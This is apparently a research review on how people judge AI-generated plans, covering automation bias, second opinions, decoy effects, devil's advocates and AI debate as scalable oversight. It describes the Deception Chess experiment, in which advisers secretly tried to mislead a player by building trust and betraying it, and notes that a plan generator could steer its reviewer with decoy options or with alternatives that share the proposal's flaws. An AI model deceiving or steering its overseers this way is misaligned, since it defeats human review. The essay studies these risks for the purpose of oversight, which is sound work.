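The emphasis on timing suggests that the director could write down what worries her about moving the records, and roughly how she would do it, before she opens either plan. The flight-planning experiments didn't test this precaution, but they give a reason to expect some benefit, since the sketching pilots in Case 1 noticed the uncertainty in the forecast while making their own plan.

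### Whether the suggestion is worth having

Good suggestions improve pilots' choices and poor ones worsen them, so the value of a suggestion depends on how often the computer is wrong and how much harm a wrong suggestion does. At face value, the rates from Cases 2 and 3 mean that pilots choose badly 40% of the time when the automatic suggestion is poor, as in Case 3, compared with 10% when they draw their own routes in such cases. When the suggestion is good, as in Case 2, they never choose badly, compared with 40% of the time when they draw their own routes.

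If the computer's suggestion were poor on ten of 100 flights, pilots with suggestions would make four bad choices, and pilots without them would make 37 (36 on the 90 ordinary flights and one on the other ten). If all bad choices were equally serious, the suggestions would be well worth having.

But the bad choices are not equally serious. A bad choice in Case 2 wastes eight minutes and some fuel, while one in Case 3 could take an aircraft between two severe storms. If an inefficient route counts as 1 unit of harm and a dangerous one as 100, the four bad choices made with suggestions total 400 units, and the 37 made without them total 136. On that scale, suggestions do more good than harm only if fewer than about 1.3% of them are poor.

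These rates come from ten pilots on one case each, so the exact threshold is unreliable. But the calculation shows that a generator can look worthwhile on average accuracy even when its rare failures outweigh all its ordinary benefits. The same problem applies to the director's decision if most poor plans would only waste her staff's time but a few would lead to lost allergy records.

In Case 4, the researchers could not say which choice was right. The flight was from Albuquerque to New Orleans, with a single thunderstorm near Dallas. Going north saved about three minutes and 2% of the fuel, but the storm was moving slowly north-east, and pilots normally pass on the upwind side of a storm. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three kept to the original route at a higher altitude. Seven pilots in the automatic group chose the computer's northern route, compared with five in each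 of the other two groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The pilots who went south had mostly seen the same figures as the others, but were willing to accept worse figures to stay farther from the storm. Layton and colleagues do not know whether these pilots differed from the others in their values, training or expectations about the weather. They conclude that people need tools for making their own alternatives even when the computer offers some, because no suggestion will suit everyone. At the hospital, two competent directors could likewise understand the same pair of plans and choose differently without either making a mistake.

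The pilots liked the system, though this doesn't show how well they used it. One said that using it was "like delegating responsibility", and meant this as praise.

Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer instead show the best route of each kind, for example one north of a storm and one south of it, and leave the pilot to choose. They expected that choosing between several routes would make pilots look at the weather data, as sketching did. They also suggested a warning when a route passed too close to a developing storm. They tested neither idea, and they warned that pilots might consider only the computer's routes and miss a better one. Later researchers have tested second opinions and different ways of displaying them.

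### Players who compare their own plan with the machine's

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate, write their orders in secret and then reveal them at the same time. A player who receives advice on moves can therefore compare it with their own plan. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) adapted Cicero, an AI system that plays Diplomacy at a high level, to suggest moves and messages to human players. Over about a dozen games, novices accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves and veterans accepted 6.4%.

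The veterans may have rejected most of the advice because their own moves were as good, or because they were too confident to take help from a system that plays better than most people. Researchers can't tell which from the acceptance rates alone. They would also need to know how good each suggested move was compared with the one the player made instead, which in a game of negotiation depends on what six other people would have done.

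The same problem affects figures from commercial use. During a six-month trial that began in mid-2020, dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32% of the route suggestions they received from a program called Flyways, according to Aerospace America. That is almost the same as the figure for the Diplomacy novices. It doesn't show whether the dispatchers were right to reject the rest or turned down many good suggestions.

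In the Diplomacy experiment, some advice also helped novices compete with experienced players, and having advice available could help even players who didn't follow it. Likewise, an alternative that the director rejects may still be useful if it makes her notice something about the proposal. Researchers who count only how often people switch to the alternative would miss that benefit.

### Judging and editing a single plan

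In most recent experiments with language models, participants see only one plan, with no alternative. They decide whether the plan is good enough or try to improve it. The results are therefore relevant to reviewing a proposal on its own, which is the kind of review that adding an alternative is meant to make better.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an experiment in which 248 people used a language-model agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent first wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulated environment. The researchers varied whether users edited the plan and whether they took part in carrying it out.

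The agents worked well when the plan was good and the user was involved where necessary during execution. But users easily misplaced their trust when a plan looked plausible. Editing a plan lets a person correct it only if she sees what is wrong. A director who edits the plan for the weekend move might change the start time, add a rest break for the engineers, and feel more responsible for the result, without discovering that the export function doesn't work.

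Editing also differs from comparing two plans because the edited plan usually keeps the structure of the original. Turning a weekend move into a six-week one, for example, would take a very large edit. Editing shares this limitation with alternatives that differ from the proposal in only one or two steps.

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) measured people's trust in a planner separately from their ability to judge its plans. Participants evaluated plans from language models and from a conventional planning program, and answered questions about how much they trusted the planner. Each plan was definitely correct or incorrect. A plan's correctness had the largest influence on both measures.

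People judged plans more accurately when the language model explained its plan, but they hardly trusted the planner more. When the model could refine a plan, there were signs that trust increased, but people's judgments did not improve significantly. The study was preliminary, and refinement may have improved judgment without the effect reaching significance. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about using refinement as a form of review. If the director objects to the weekend move and the generator immediately sends a revised version, the speed and politeness of the revision may reassure her about parts of the plan that nobody has checked.

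The experiment also gives some support to Leike and colleagues' argument that an explanation makes evaluation easier. However, its explanations described plans in a small, formally defined world, where a person could check them against the rules.

### Finding errors in an agent's finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research, with 12 people in each, on how well people find errors in a record of what an agent did, rather than in a plan for what it will do. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and runs code on a person's behalf. It shows its plan before it starts, and the user can change the plan, take over the browser or talk to the agent during the work. Afterwards, the user can go through a written log of every action, summaries of groups of actions and a series of screenshots.

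In the first study, all the participants worked at a large technology company and already knew about AI agents. They ran three tasks at once, which the researchers had chosen because the agent sometimes got such tasks wrong. The person and the agent together got the result wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website, and ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium.

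Some of the errors were small and easy to see in the browser. One participant asked for garlic puffs and fries along with the pizza. The log recorded three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Several participants said that the log was too long and repetitive to review, especially when they came back to a task after doing something else.

Participants also changed their minds about what counted as a correct result. One noticed an error and decided it was acceptable, and others altered the task after seeing the first answer. The researchers adjusted their scoring when this happened. In a real review, a change like this may be a sensible response to new information, or the reviewer may be talking herself into accepting whatever the agent has produced. The director could guard against the latter by writing down before the move what would count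 as a failed copy.

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of its process, a summary built around citations, and one built around a specification of the task. Each participant saw tasks that the agent had already finished and judged whether its answers were correct. People found the most errors with the specification, which they also liked best, and the fewest with the flowchart, which they liked least.

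Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task in a reasonable way. A flowchart makes that kind of reasoning easier because it shows the overall process and leaves out the details of each step, where the errors were. In a plan for moving hospital records, for example, "copy, verify, switch over" would look reasonable even if the verification step checked only that the files had the right names. However, people felt lost when the process was removed altogether.

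The third study tested a new interface that combined the lessons of the first two studies. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions so that a person could check each against the evidence. The researchers measured its effects with Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations and corrects for small samples.

| What the researchers measured | Effect of the new interface (Hedges' g) |
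|---|---|
| Time to find errors | −0.65 |
| Accuracy of the final decision | 0.18 |
| Confidence that the agent was right, among people who missed an error | 0.85 |

Participants found errors faster with the new interface, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. The interface made its assumptions explicit, and someone who checks a list of assumptions and finds nothing wrong has some reason to feel more confident. But participants were more confident that the agent was right even when they had missed an error.

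Saving time without losing accuracy is an improvement by Shlegeris's proposed standard, since the reviewer could use the time for another check. But whether she does depends on her confidence. If she is wrongly sure of her judgment, she will approve a plan that she might otherwise have asked an engineer to look at. The study had only 12 participants, so all three estimates are imprecise, and it can't rule out a moderate effect on accuracy in either direction.

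Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the usual practice of listing and summarising an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability". They also cite He and colleagues as evidence that involving users in planning does not lead to appropriate trust. Their own studies do not show that people are unable to oversee agents. People found more errors with the specification than with the flowchart, so the form of the record matters, and better forms may exist.

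None of the three studies gave participants a second answer to compare with the first. A second answer might have helped with the aquarium passes. If another agent had calculated a different saving, participants would have known that at least one answer was wrong and that they should check the prices. But both agents could have made the same mistake, such as charging for a two-year-old who gets in free.

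## Experiments on how alternatives are presented

People might check an AI system's answer better if they see a second answer beside it. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested this in three experiments, having registered their measures and analyses in advance. Participants judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. An AI model gave an answer for every review and got 15 right.

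### Second opinions

In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants saw only the AI's answer. The rest also saw the answer of another person, who had judged the same review earlier without AI help. Depending on the group, this second opinion agreed with the AI on 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews.

In all three groups, second opinions reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. In the group whose second opinions agreed with the AI most often, people accepted wrong AI answers about 12 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about 6 points more often. Accuracy didn't change significantly. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the 6-point loss applied to three times as many reviews as the 12-point gain. At these rates, a second opinion improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about two-thirds of the time.

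The second opinions were also poor. Lu and colleagues report how often the second opinions agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. These rates imply that the second opinions were correct about 72%, 52% and 42% of the time in the three groups. None was as accurate as the AI. When the second opinion disagreed, people relied on the AI less, whether or not the AI was right. They saw no reasons for either answer, so they had little information beyond the disagreement.

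The second experiment, with 516 people, used the same human judgements, but the researchers told half of the participants who saw them that they came from another AI model. The label made little difference. In two of the four groups with second opinions, people were significantly less accurate than those without a second opinion. A real second model would make different mistakes from humans, and the experiment didn't test how participants would respond to them.

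In the third experiment, 336 people either had no second opinion or could request one by pressing a button. People who had the button still rejected more of the AI's right answers and didn't accept significantly fewer of its wrong ones, even though most of them never pressed it. An exploratory analysis found a more hopeful result among 31 people who requested at least one second opinion from advisers who usually agreed with the AI. The researchers matched each of them with a similar person who had no button. Those who asked accepted 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for their matches, and did not reject significantly more of its right ones. When the advisers usually disagreed with the AI, people who asked relied on it less, even when it was right.

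People who choose to ask may differ from those who don't in ways that matching on education and similar traits can't account for. Thirty-one pairs are also too few to rule out some increase in under-reliance. But the idea is plausible, because people asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong.

The median participant in the first experiment also spent only 176 seconds on the whole task, or about nine seconds for each review of nearly 300 words. Most people can't read that quickly, so these results describe how people use advice when they skim. The hospital's director would have more time, and with two plans she could compare the reasons for each as well as see that they disagree.

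### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that decision aids should usually stop making recommendations. He asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you evidence for and against that option and any others you raise. Miller calls Prudence's approach "evaluative AI".

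If the director were leaning towards the weekend move, such a system might tell her that staff would enter data only once, but that nobody has tested returning to the old records. She could then ask for the same kind of evidence about the staged move. Miller expects this to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, since she would have no recommendation to follow or reject. He intends it for infrequent, fairly high-stakes decisions like the hospital's, where the person is accountable and has time to explore.

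Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The evidence came from a measure called weight of evidence. For a feature x and a possible answer h, it is

log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)].

If 60% of expensive houses and 15% of other houses are very well built, good construction multiplies the odds that a house is expensive by four. The logarithm lets the system add the evidence from several features if the features are independent.

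One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence but wasn't told which price it concerned. A third, the evaluative group, saw evidence for and against all three prices, without a prediction. Participants who saw the prediction agreed with 74% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 53% in the evaluative group. They disagreed with 18% of its right answers, compared with 24% in the evaluative group. The second group disagreed with 41% of the right answers, probably because they couldn't tell what the evidence was about.

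The evaluative group also did better on the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a person's stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. The group averaged 0.27, compared with 0.29 and 0.30 in the other groups, and took no longer than they did.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such gain. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts about them. The evaluative group had to click to see the evidence for each side. Of its 91 members, 57 opened both sides every time, usually within a few seconds of each other, and the rest skipped some or all of the evidence. The group's average Brier score was 0.23, the worst of the five groups, though the differences among the groups weren't statistically significant. People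 who saw only a recommendation scored 0.17, and people without AI help scored 0.20.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared five conditions with 290 people. Participants looked at 16 words and decided whether a theme was present. Accuracy didn't differ significantly among the conditions, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present.

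| | House prices | Incomes | Word puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 302 | 375 | 290 |
| Judgements per person | 12 | 4 | 20 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| How often the AI was right | 50% | 75% | 70% |
| How evaluative group got evidence | Shown automatically | By clicking | By exploring |
| Accuracy of evaluative group | Better | No significant difference | No significant difference |

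### Why the tests disagree

The AI's accuracy probably explains much of the disagreement. Le and colleagues chose houses so that their model was wrong about half of them, which favours hiding its prediction. In their experiment, the evaluative design reduced over-reliance by about 21 points and raised under-reliance by about 7. At those rates, hiding the prediction would help people respond correctly to the AI more often only if the AI was right less than about 76% of the time. The model in the income study was right about 75% of the time, so hiding its prediction should have helped little or not at all. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI that recommends with one that analyses and one that plays devil's advocate. Its results are compatible with this explanation, because the analyser seemed preferable mainly when the AI performed poorly.

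The number of possible answers may matter too. When there are only two, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so showing the evidence for each adds little. With three possible house prices, people could see that the low and medium prices had similar support, and some wrote that this made them less sure. The director also has at least three options, since she can reject both plans.

Hiding the evidence behind a button may have hurt as well. In the income study, people who saw the same evidence automatically did better, scoring 0.19 on average, although the difference could be due to chance. Scores based on four judgements per person are also noisy, so the study could have missed a small benefit, but its averages were in the opposite direction.

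Benk and Miller's result matters even though accuracy was equal. They measured the evidence threshold as

c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)],

where H is the share of real themes that people accept, F is the share of false ones they accept, and Z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. A lower c means that people say yes more readily. Recommendations alone lowered it by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34.

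Suppose a reviewer approves 69% of good plans and 31% of bad ones. If her threshold for approval fell by 0.34 while her ability to tell the plans apart stayed the same, she would approve 80% of the good plans and 44% of the bad ones. With equal numbers of good and bad plans, her accuracy would fall only from 69% to 68%. But the hospital would be worse off if approving a bad plan can lose allergy records and rejecting a good one only causes a delay.

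The evidence that evaluative AI avoids lowering the threshold is weaker. It lowered the threshold by 0.09, which was not significantly different from zero. Plain recommendations lowered it by 0.19, but the difference between the two effects could also be due to chance. People without AI help were cautious in this task too, so a lower threshold wasn't necessarily a mistake.

None of these studies tested Miller's idea on the kind of decisions he had in mind. The participants were members of the public making small judgements for small payments. Miller also helped to run two of the three studies. In all three, the AI supplied the evidence, which can be misleading even without a recommendation. For one expensive house, every piece of evidence pointed to a medium price, and every participant chose that price. A generator that writes the lists of advantages and drawbacks can therefore steer the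 director without recommending anything.

### Judging plans together or separately

Some features are hard to judge without a comparison. Christopher Hsee showed this in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996) with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered an average of $27 for the larger one and $19 for the smaller. Those who saw only the larger one offered $20, and those who saw only the smaller one offered $24. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot without seeing another dictionary, but they can judge a torn cover on its own.

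The weekend move's 60 hours on paper are hard to judge alone, like the number of entries, while a polished timetable is easy to judge, like the cover. A director who sees one plan may therefore judge it mainly on presentation. An alternative helps her judge the harder features, but only those on which the plans differ. A generator could therefore protect the weekend move by offering an alternative with the same weaknesses. She could counter this by asking for a plan that is strong where the proposal seems weakest.

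Comparison can also make small differences look too important. Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue in *Distinction Bias* that people who see options side by side overestimate how much the difference will matter to them later, when they live with only one. On paper, 50 hours looks clearly better than 55, but ward staff might hardly notice the difference. The director may do better to read each plan alone before comparing them, and to ask what each difference would change on a ward.

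### Decoys

Adding a worse option can change which of the others people choose. Suppose the generator favours the weekend move and adds a third plan, a move over a long weekend that costs more and keeps the wards on paper for longer. This plan is worse than the weekend move in every way, but it still finishes sooner than the staged move. Nobody should choose it, but it may make the weekend move look better because the weekend move is now clearly better than one of the other plans.

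Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) reported the attraction effect in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, using choices among products such as cars, restaurants and beers. They found that adding an option can increase the share of people who pick one of the existing options, which contradicts a basic assumption of many theories of choice.

Later researchers often failed to reproduce the attraction effect. Yang and Lynn (2014) made 91 attempts and obtained a reliable effect in 11. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found it mainly when they described options with numbers, and rarely when people saw pictures or experienced the options directly. Huber and his co-authors replied that the effect needs certain conditions, such as people noticing that the decoy is worse and not already having a strong preference.

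The decoy effect is probably weak for long plans written in prose, since a busy reader may never notice that one plan is worse than another on every count. But a table that scores each plan for cost, time and ward-hours would make the decoy easy to recognise, and it presents the options as numbers. The format that makes plans easiest to compare may therefore also make a decoy most effective. A simple precaution is to have a program remove any plan that another beats on every listed measure before the director sees the table. She should still be able to look up the removed plans, in case the measures omit something.

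### How many plans to show

Ten plans are more likely than two to include a very good one, but the director has to divide her time among them. If she has three hours, she can spend 90 minutes on each of two plans or 18 minutes on each of ten.

Experiments vary widely in whether they find that too many options put people off choosing. In the best-known one, reported in *When Choice Is Demotivating*, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) offered shoppers a tasting stand with either six jams or 24. About 30% of those who stopped at the smaller display later bought a jar, compared with 3% at the larger one. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 experiments and found that the average effect of offering more options was close to zero, with large differences between studies. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) found that large sets cause more trouble when the options are complex, the decision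 is difficult and people are unsure what they want.

All three conditions probably hold for a plan to move hospital records, which is a reason to show few plans. But most of these studies measured whether people bought something or felt satisfied, not whether they chose well. A short list also gives more power to whoever draws it up, as in the models of agenda setting. If the generator searches 50 plans and shows two, the director could ask for a one-line description of each of the other 48 and ask to see any that interest her.

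### Devil's advocates and rival plans in groups

Management researchers have compared two ways of building disagreement into planning. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks the proposed plan but doesn't have to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, someone uses the same information to build a second plan on opposing assumptions, and the group debates the two, which is very close to checking a proposal against an alternative. For example, if the weekend move assumes that staff cope best with one sharp change, the second plan would assume that they cope best with gradual change.

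Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, combined the experiments on both methods. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation with no built-in disagreement. Schwenk did not find the same clear advantage for dialectical inquiry. One possible reason is that when people are given a rival plan, they focus on choosing between the two and stop looking for flaws that both share. An alternative may therefore work better when it is presented with direct criticism of the proposal.

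An earlier experiment is more favourable to rival plans. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) found that groups using either method produced better recommendations than groups that simply sought consensus, and that dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than the other method. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more eager to work together again, so a hospital that asked its managers which method they preferred might well pick the least effective one.

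People often play devil's advocate badly, perhaps because they don't believe what they are saying or worry about annoying their colleagues. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested a language model, GPT-3.5, in the role. Groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from a separate AI model. That model was right 66% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time about Black defendants with few previous crimes, a group largely missing from its training data.

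The advocate challenged either the AI's advice or the majority's opinion, and either asked questions at the start or took part throughout the discussion. Groups relied on the AI significantly more appropriately when the advocate argued against the AI throughout. Arguing against the majority had no significant effect. For the director, this suggests telling an advocate to attack the proposal even when nobody on her team has endorsed it yet.

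The improvement came mainly in cases like those in the AI's training data, and much less in the cases where the AI did worst. The advocate may have known no better than the group where the AI was likely to be wrong. The groups that performed best rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, which resembles the 1986 finding that the consensus groups were the most satisfied.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) found a larger gain in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates, with each member holding some information that the others lacked. When a language model followed the discussion, 57% of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 33% of groups without help. The model didn't know the candidates' ratings. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members to speak, and suggested another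 candidate when the group seemed to be settling too early.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from suggesting another candidate, because the same groups received all three kinds of help. Success also required all three members to vote for the right person. Groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the improvement may have come from turning a correct majority into full agreement. A director who decides alone wouldn't benefit from that, but she might benefit from a system that drew out what the pharmacist and the ward managers know.

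Other trials have measured people's experience more than the quality of their decisions. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 groups of one junior and three senior members. Counterarguments from a language model improved the atmosphere and made people more satisfied. When the system also passed on the junior member's own objections in disguise, the junior member took part more but felt less safe. In interviews for *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior member said that an AI advocate made them feel less alone in disagreeing, while another doubted that it was worth the effort if the decision came out the same.

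*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that research on AI devil's advocates has concentrated on tasks with verifiable answers. A plan for a hospital move has no such answer, and an AI told to object will object to a good plan as readily as a bad one. The director therefore learns nothing from the fact that it objected. She has to judge whether the particular objection is true, for instance by asking an engineer to try going back to the old records.

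## Experiments in which advisers argue for rival options

An objection to a plan is more informative if a second adviser can answer it, as in a debate. Researchers have usually tested debate by giving a judge two answers to a question, one right and one wrong, and having advisers argue for them. Some judges were people and others were AI models, and results from one group have been a poor guide to results from the other.

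### Early results with human judges

Two experiments from 2022 used science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words and questions that take careful reading to answer. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to each question and to pick short quotations as evidence. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to look at the story and this material. Quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments didn't help. The researchers suspected this was because the writers had worked separately and so hadn't pointed out flaws in each other's arguments.

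A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), tested this by adding rebuttals. Its 16 judges, the better-performing half of a larger group, had up to five minutes for each judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations alone, 72.8% with the arguments as well, and 72.2% with the rebuttals too. These differences were not statistically significant.

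Debate did better when judges couldn't see the story at all. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used hired human debaters, some from a university debating team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models argue instead. Human judges were right 88% of the time after these debates, compared with 60% without help.

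The later debates differed from the earlier ones in several ways, but the most important is probably access to the story. Judges who could search the story themselves needed less help finding the right passage. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that some of the gains from debate may therefore come from finding evidence rather than from better checking. The benefit of quotations in the first experiment supports this explanation.

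The hospital director is in a similar position when the answer is in a document she has no time to read, such as a 300-page contract with the old system's supplier. Two advisers who quote from the contract could show her its terms for returning to the old records. But these early results are much less encouraging for decisions where she already has the facts and has to weigh them.

### Whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs

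In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported an experiment with human judges, from whom they hid no documents. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. The statements in one pair disagreed about whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restrained an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Judges recruited online chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

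Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In the consultancy condition, which had a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The rise after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but it probably overstates the benefit. The debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing. If its members had learned nothing and guessed again, their accuracy would have risen to about 50% on average. The percentages imply that the group had 92 members, so the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy is roughly 47% to 67%, and they may still have done no better than chance. The consultancy group started near 50%, so comparing the two groups doesn't show how much of the debate group's rise came from guessing again.

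Other participants also read debates. Two groups answered alone after the debate and then discussed it, and another group answered a different question on the same topic.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, judged alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
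| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the first of these changes was significant after correction for multiple tests, but accuracy rose in every debate group. Accuracy rises from about 48% to 59% when the first three groups are combined, using the group sizes implied by their percentages. Ten points is a better estimate of the gain than sixteen, and guessing would rarely produce the final figure. The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker, because a nine-point difference in final accuracy between groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

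An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), had similar results. It compared 448 debates with 448 consultancies, which used a single adviser. The participants either accepted or doubted the scientific consensus on COVID-19, and debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy in both groups. Among people with mainstream views who got a claim wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9% with debate. A single adviser can therefore make a reviewer more confident in a mistake, which is a risk for a director who hears only from the system that wrote the proposal.

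Answers given with more confidence after a debate seem more likely to be correct. When Carro and colleagues kept only answers given with at least 75% confidence, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. Raising the threshold to 85% barely improved accuracy further and left only 28% of the answers. If the director still feels unsure after a debate, she has some reason to ask for another check.

Group accuracy also rose, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when the researchers combined judges' votes and gave more weight to confident judges. Discussion did not help. Judges who talked to one another after reading a debate went from 63.0% to 62.2%. The hospital could easily copy the voting procedure by asking a few managers to read the debate separately and vote before they meet.

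The AI judges in the same study gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (possibly by chance), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably had many of the facts already, so debate could add little. When the researchers instructed models to start with a true or false view of the topic, debate significantly helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the others. The models' results did not predict people's, which matters because researchers collect far more judgements from models than from people, in this case over 75,000 compared with 507.

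### Checking a stronger model's answer

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, tested whether debate gives a weaker model better labels for rewarding a stronger one. All the judges were AI models. The stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a critic decided for itself whether to agree. The weaker model, acting as judge, then labelled the solution right or wrong. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

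The researchers scored the labels by averaging how well the judge identified right solutions and how well it identified wrong ones. Simple accuracy would have given a high score to a judge that approved almost everything when most solutions were right. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models and had no measurable effect in the other two. Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before.

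Debate seemed to help only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the two pairings where it didn't help, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings. But the hospital could test the first condition in advance by giving a critic and the director the same 20 old plans with known faults. If the critic finds no more of the faults than she does, its objections are unlikely to help her much.

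Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single critique, without an opponent's reply, provided most of the benefit with fewer resources. Rebuttals might matter more when one side is trying to deceive, but the researchers did not require anyone to do so. They also did not determine whether rebuttals are useful during training.

### Advisers who look for the source of their disagreement

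*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) replaced the contest with a joint search for the truth. Two strong models look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After examining it, each model either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model judges the result.

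The test used 620 cases from three sets of expert-level multiple-choice questions. In each case the two advisers disagreed at first and exactly one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, could rarely answer the questions themselves.

| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| Two advisers arguing separately | 57.0% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| A joint search for the crux | 62.1% |

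The joint search beat debate by 12.9 percentage points on average, though the gain was 4.3 points with one pair of advisers and 21.3 with the other. Debate did no better than tossing a coin to choose between the two advisers, and worse than letting them argue separately.

The judge contributed very little to the higher score. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. It had only 12 disagreements to settle. The experiment therefore mainly measures how often two models agree on the right answer, and hardly tests whether a weak judge can check the crux of a disagreement. Always taking the answer of the better adviser in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the joint search, but a judge would need to know which adviser was better.

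Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are generally honest, and warn that advisers may agree on a wrong answer and lead people to rely on it too much. With stronger judges, debate did about three points better than the joint search. A person might use the crux more actively than these models did. If the two systems first disagreed about whether the pharmacy's machines can connect to both record systems, the director could ask the pharmacist before accepting their agreement. No human judges took part, so the study doesn't show whether people would do this.

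### Chess players with dishonest advisers

Choosing a chess move resembles choosing a plan more closely than answering a reading question does. The player has many options, each with a long chain of consequences, and a strong chess program can later show which were good. *Deception Chess* describes a game in which three stronger players advised a weaker one against a computer. One adviser, an organiser who wrote the account under the name Zane, was honest, while the other two secretly tried to make the player lose.

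The advised player won, but afterwards he put a 70% probability on one of the deceivers being the honest adviser. That deceiver had planned to build trust with good advice and betray him later. The deceiver thought he could well have done so if the computer opponent had held out for another 15 moves, but it played too badly.

Zane recommended a strong-looking queen move, but the player chose a quieter one after a deceiver made up a warning that the queen might get trapped. Computer analysis afterward showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so the player avoided a possibly losing mistake because of the lie. Later in the game, the player rejected a good move from Zane because it gave up a pawn, which looked suspicious.

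The player said he had concentrated on judging the moves, not the advisers. He found this much easier than thinking of moves himself, and the advisers suggested good ones he wouldn't have considered. His account slightly supports the idea that evaluating a plan is easier than producing one. It also suggests that the director could choose well this time and still end up trusting the wrong system.

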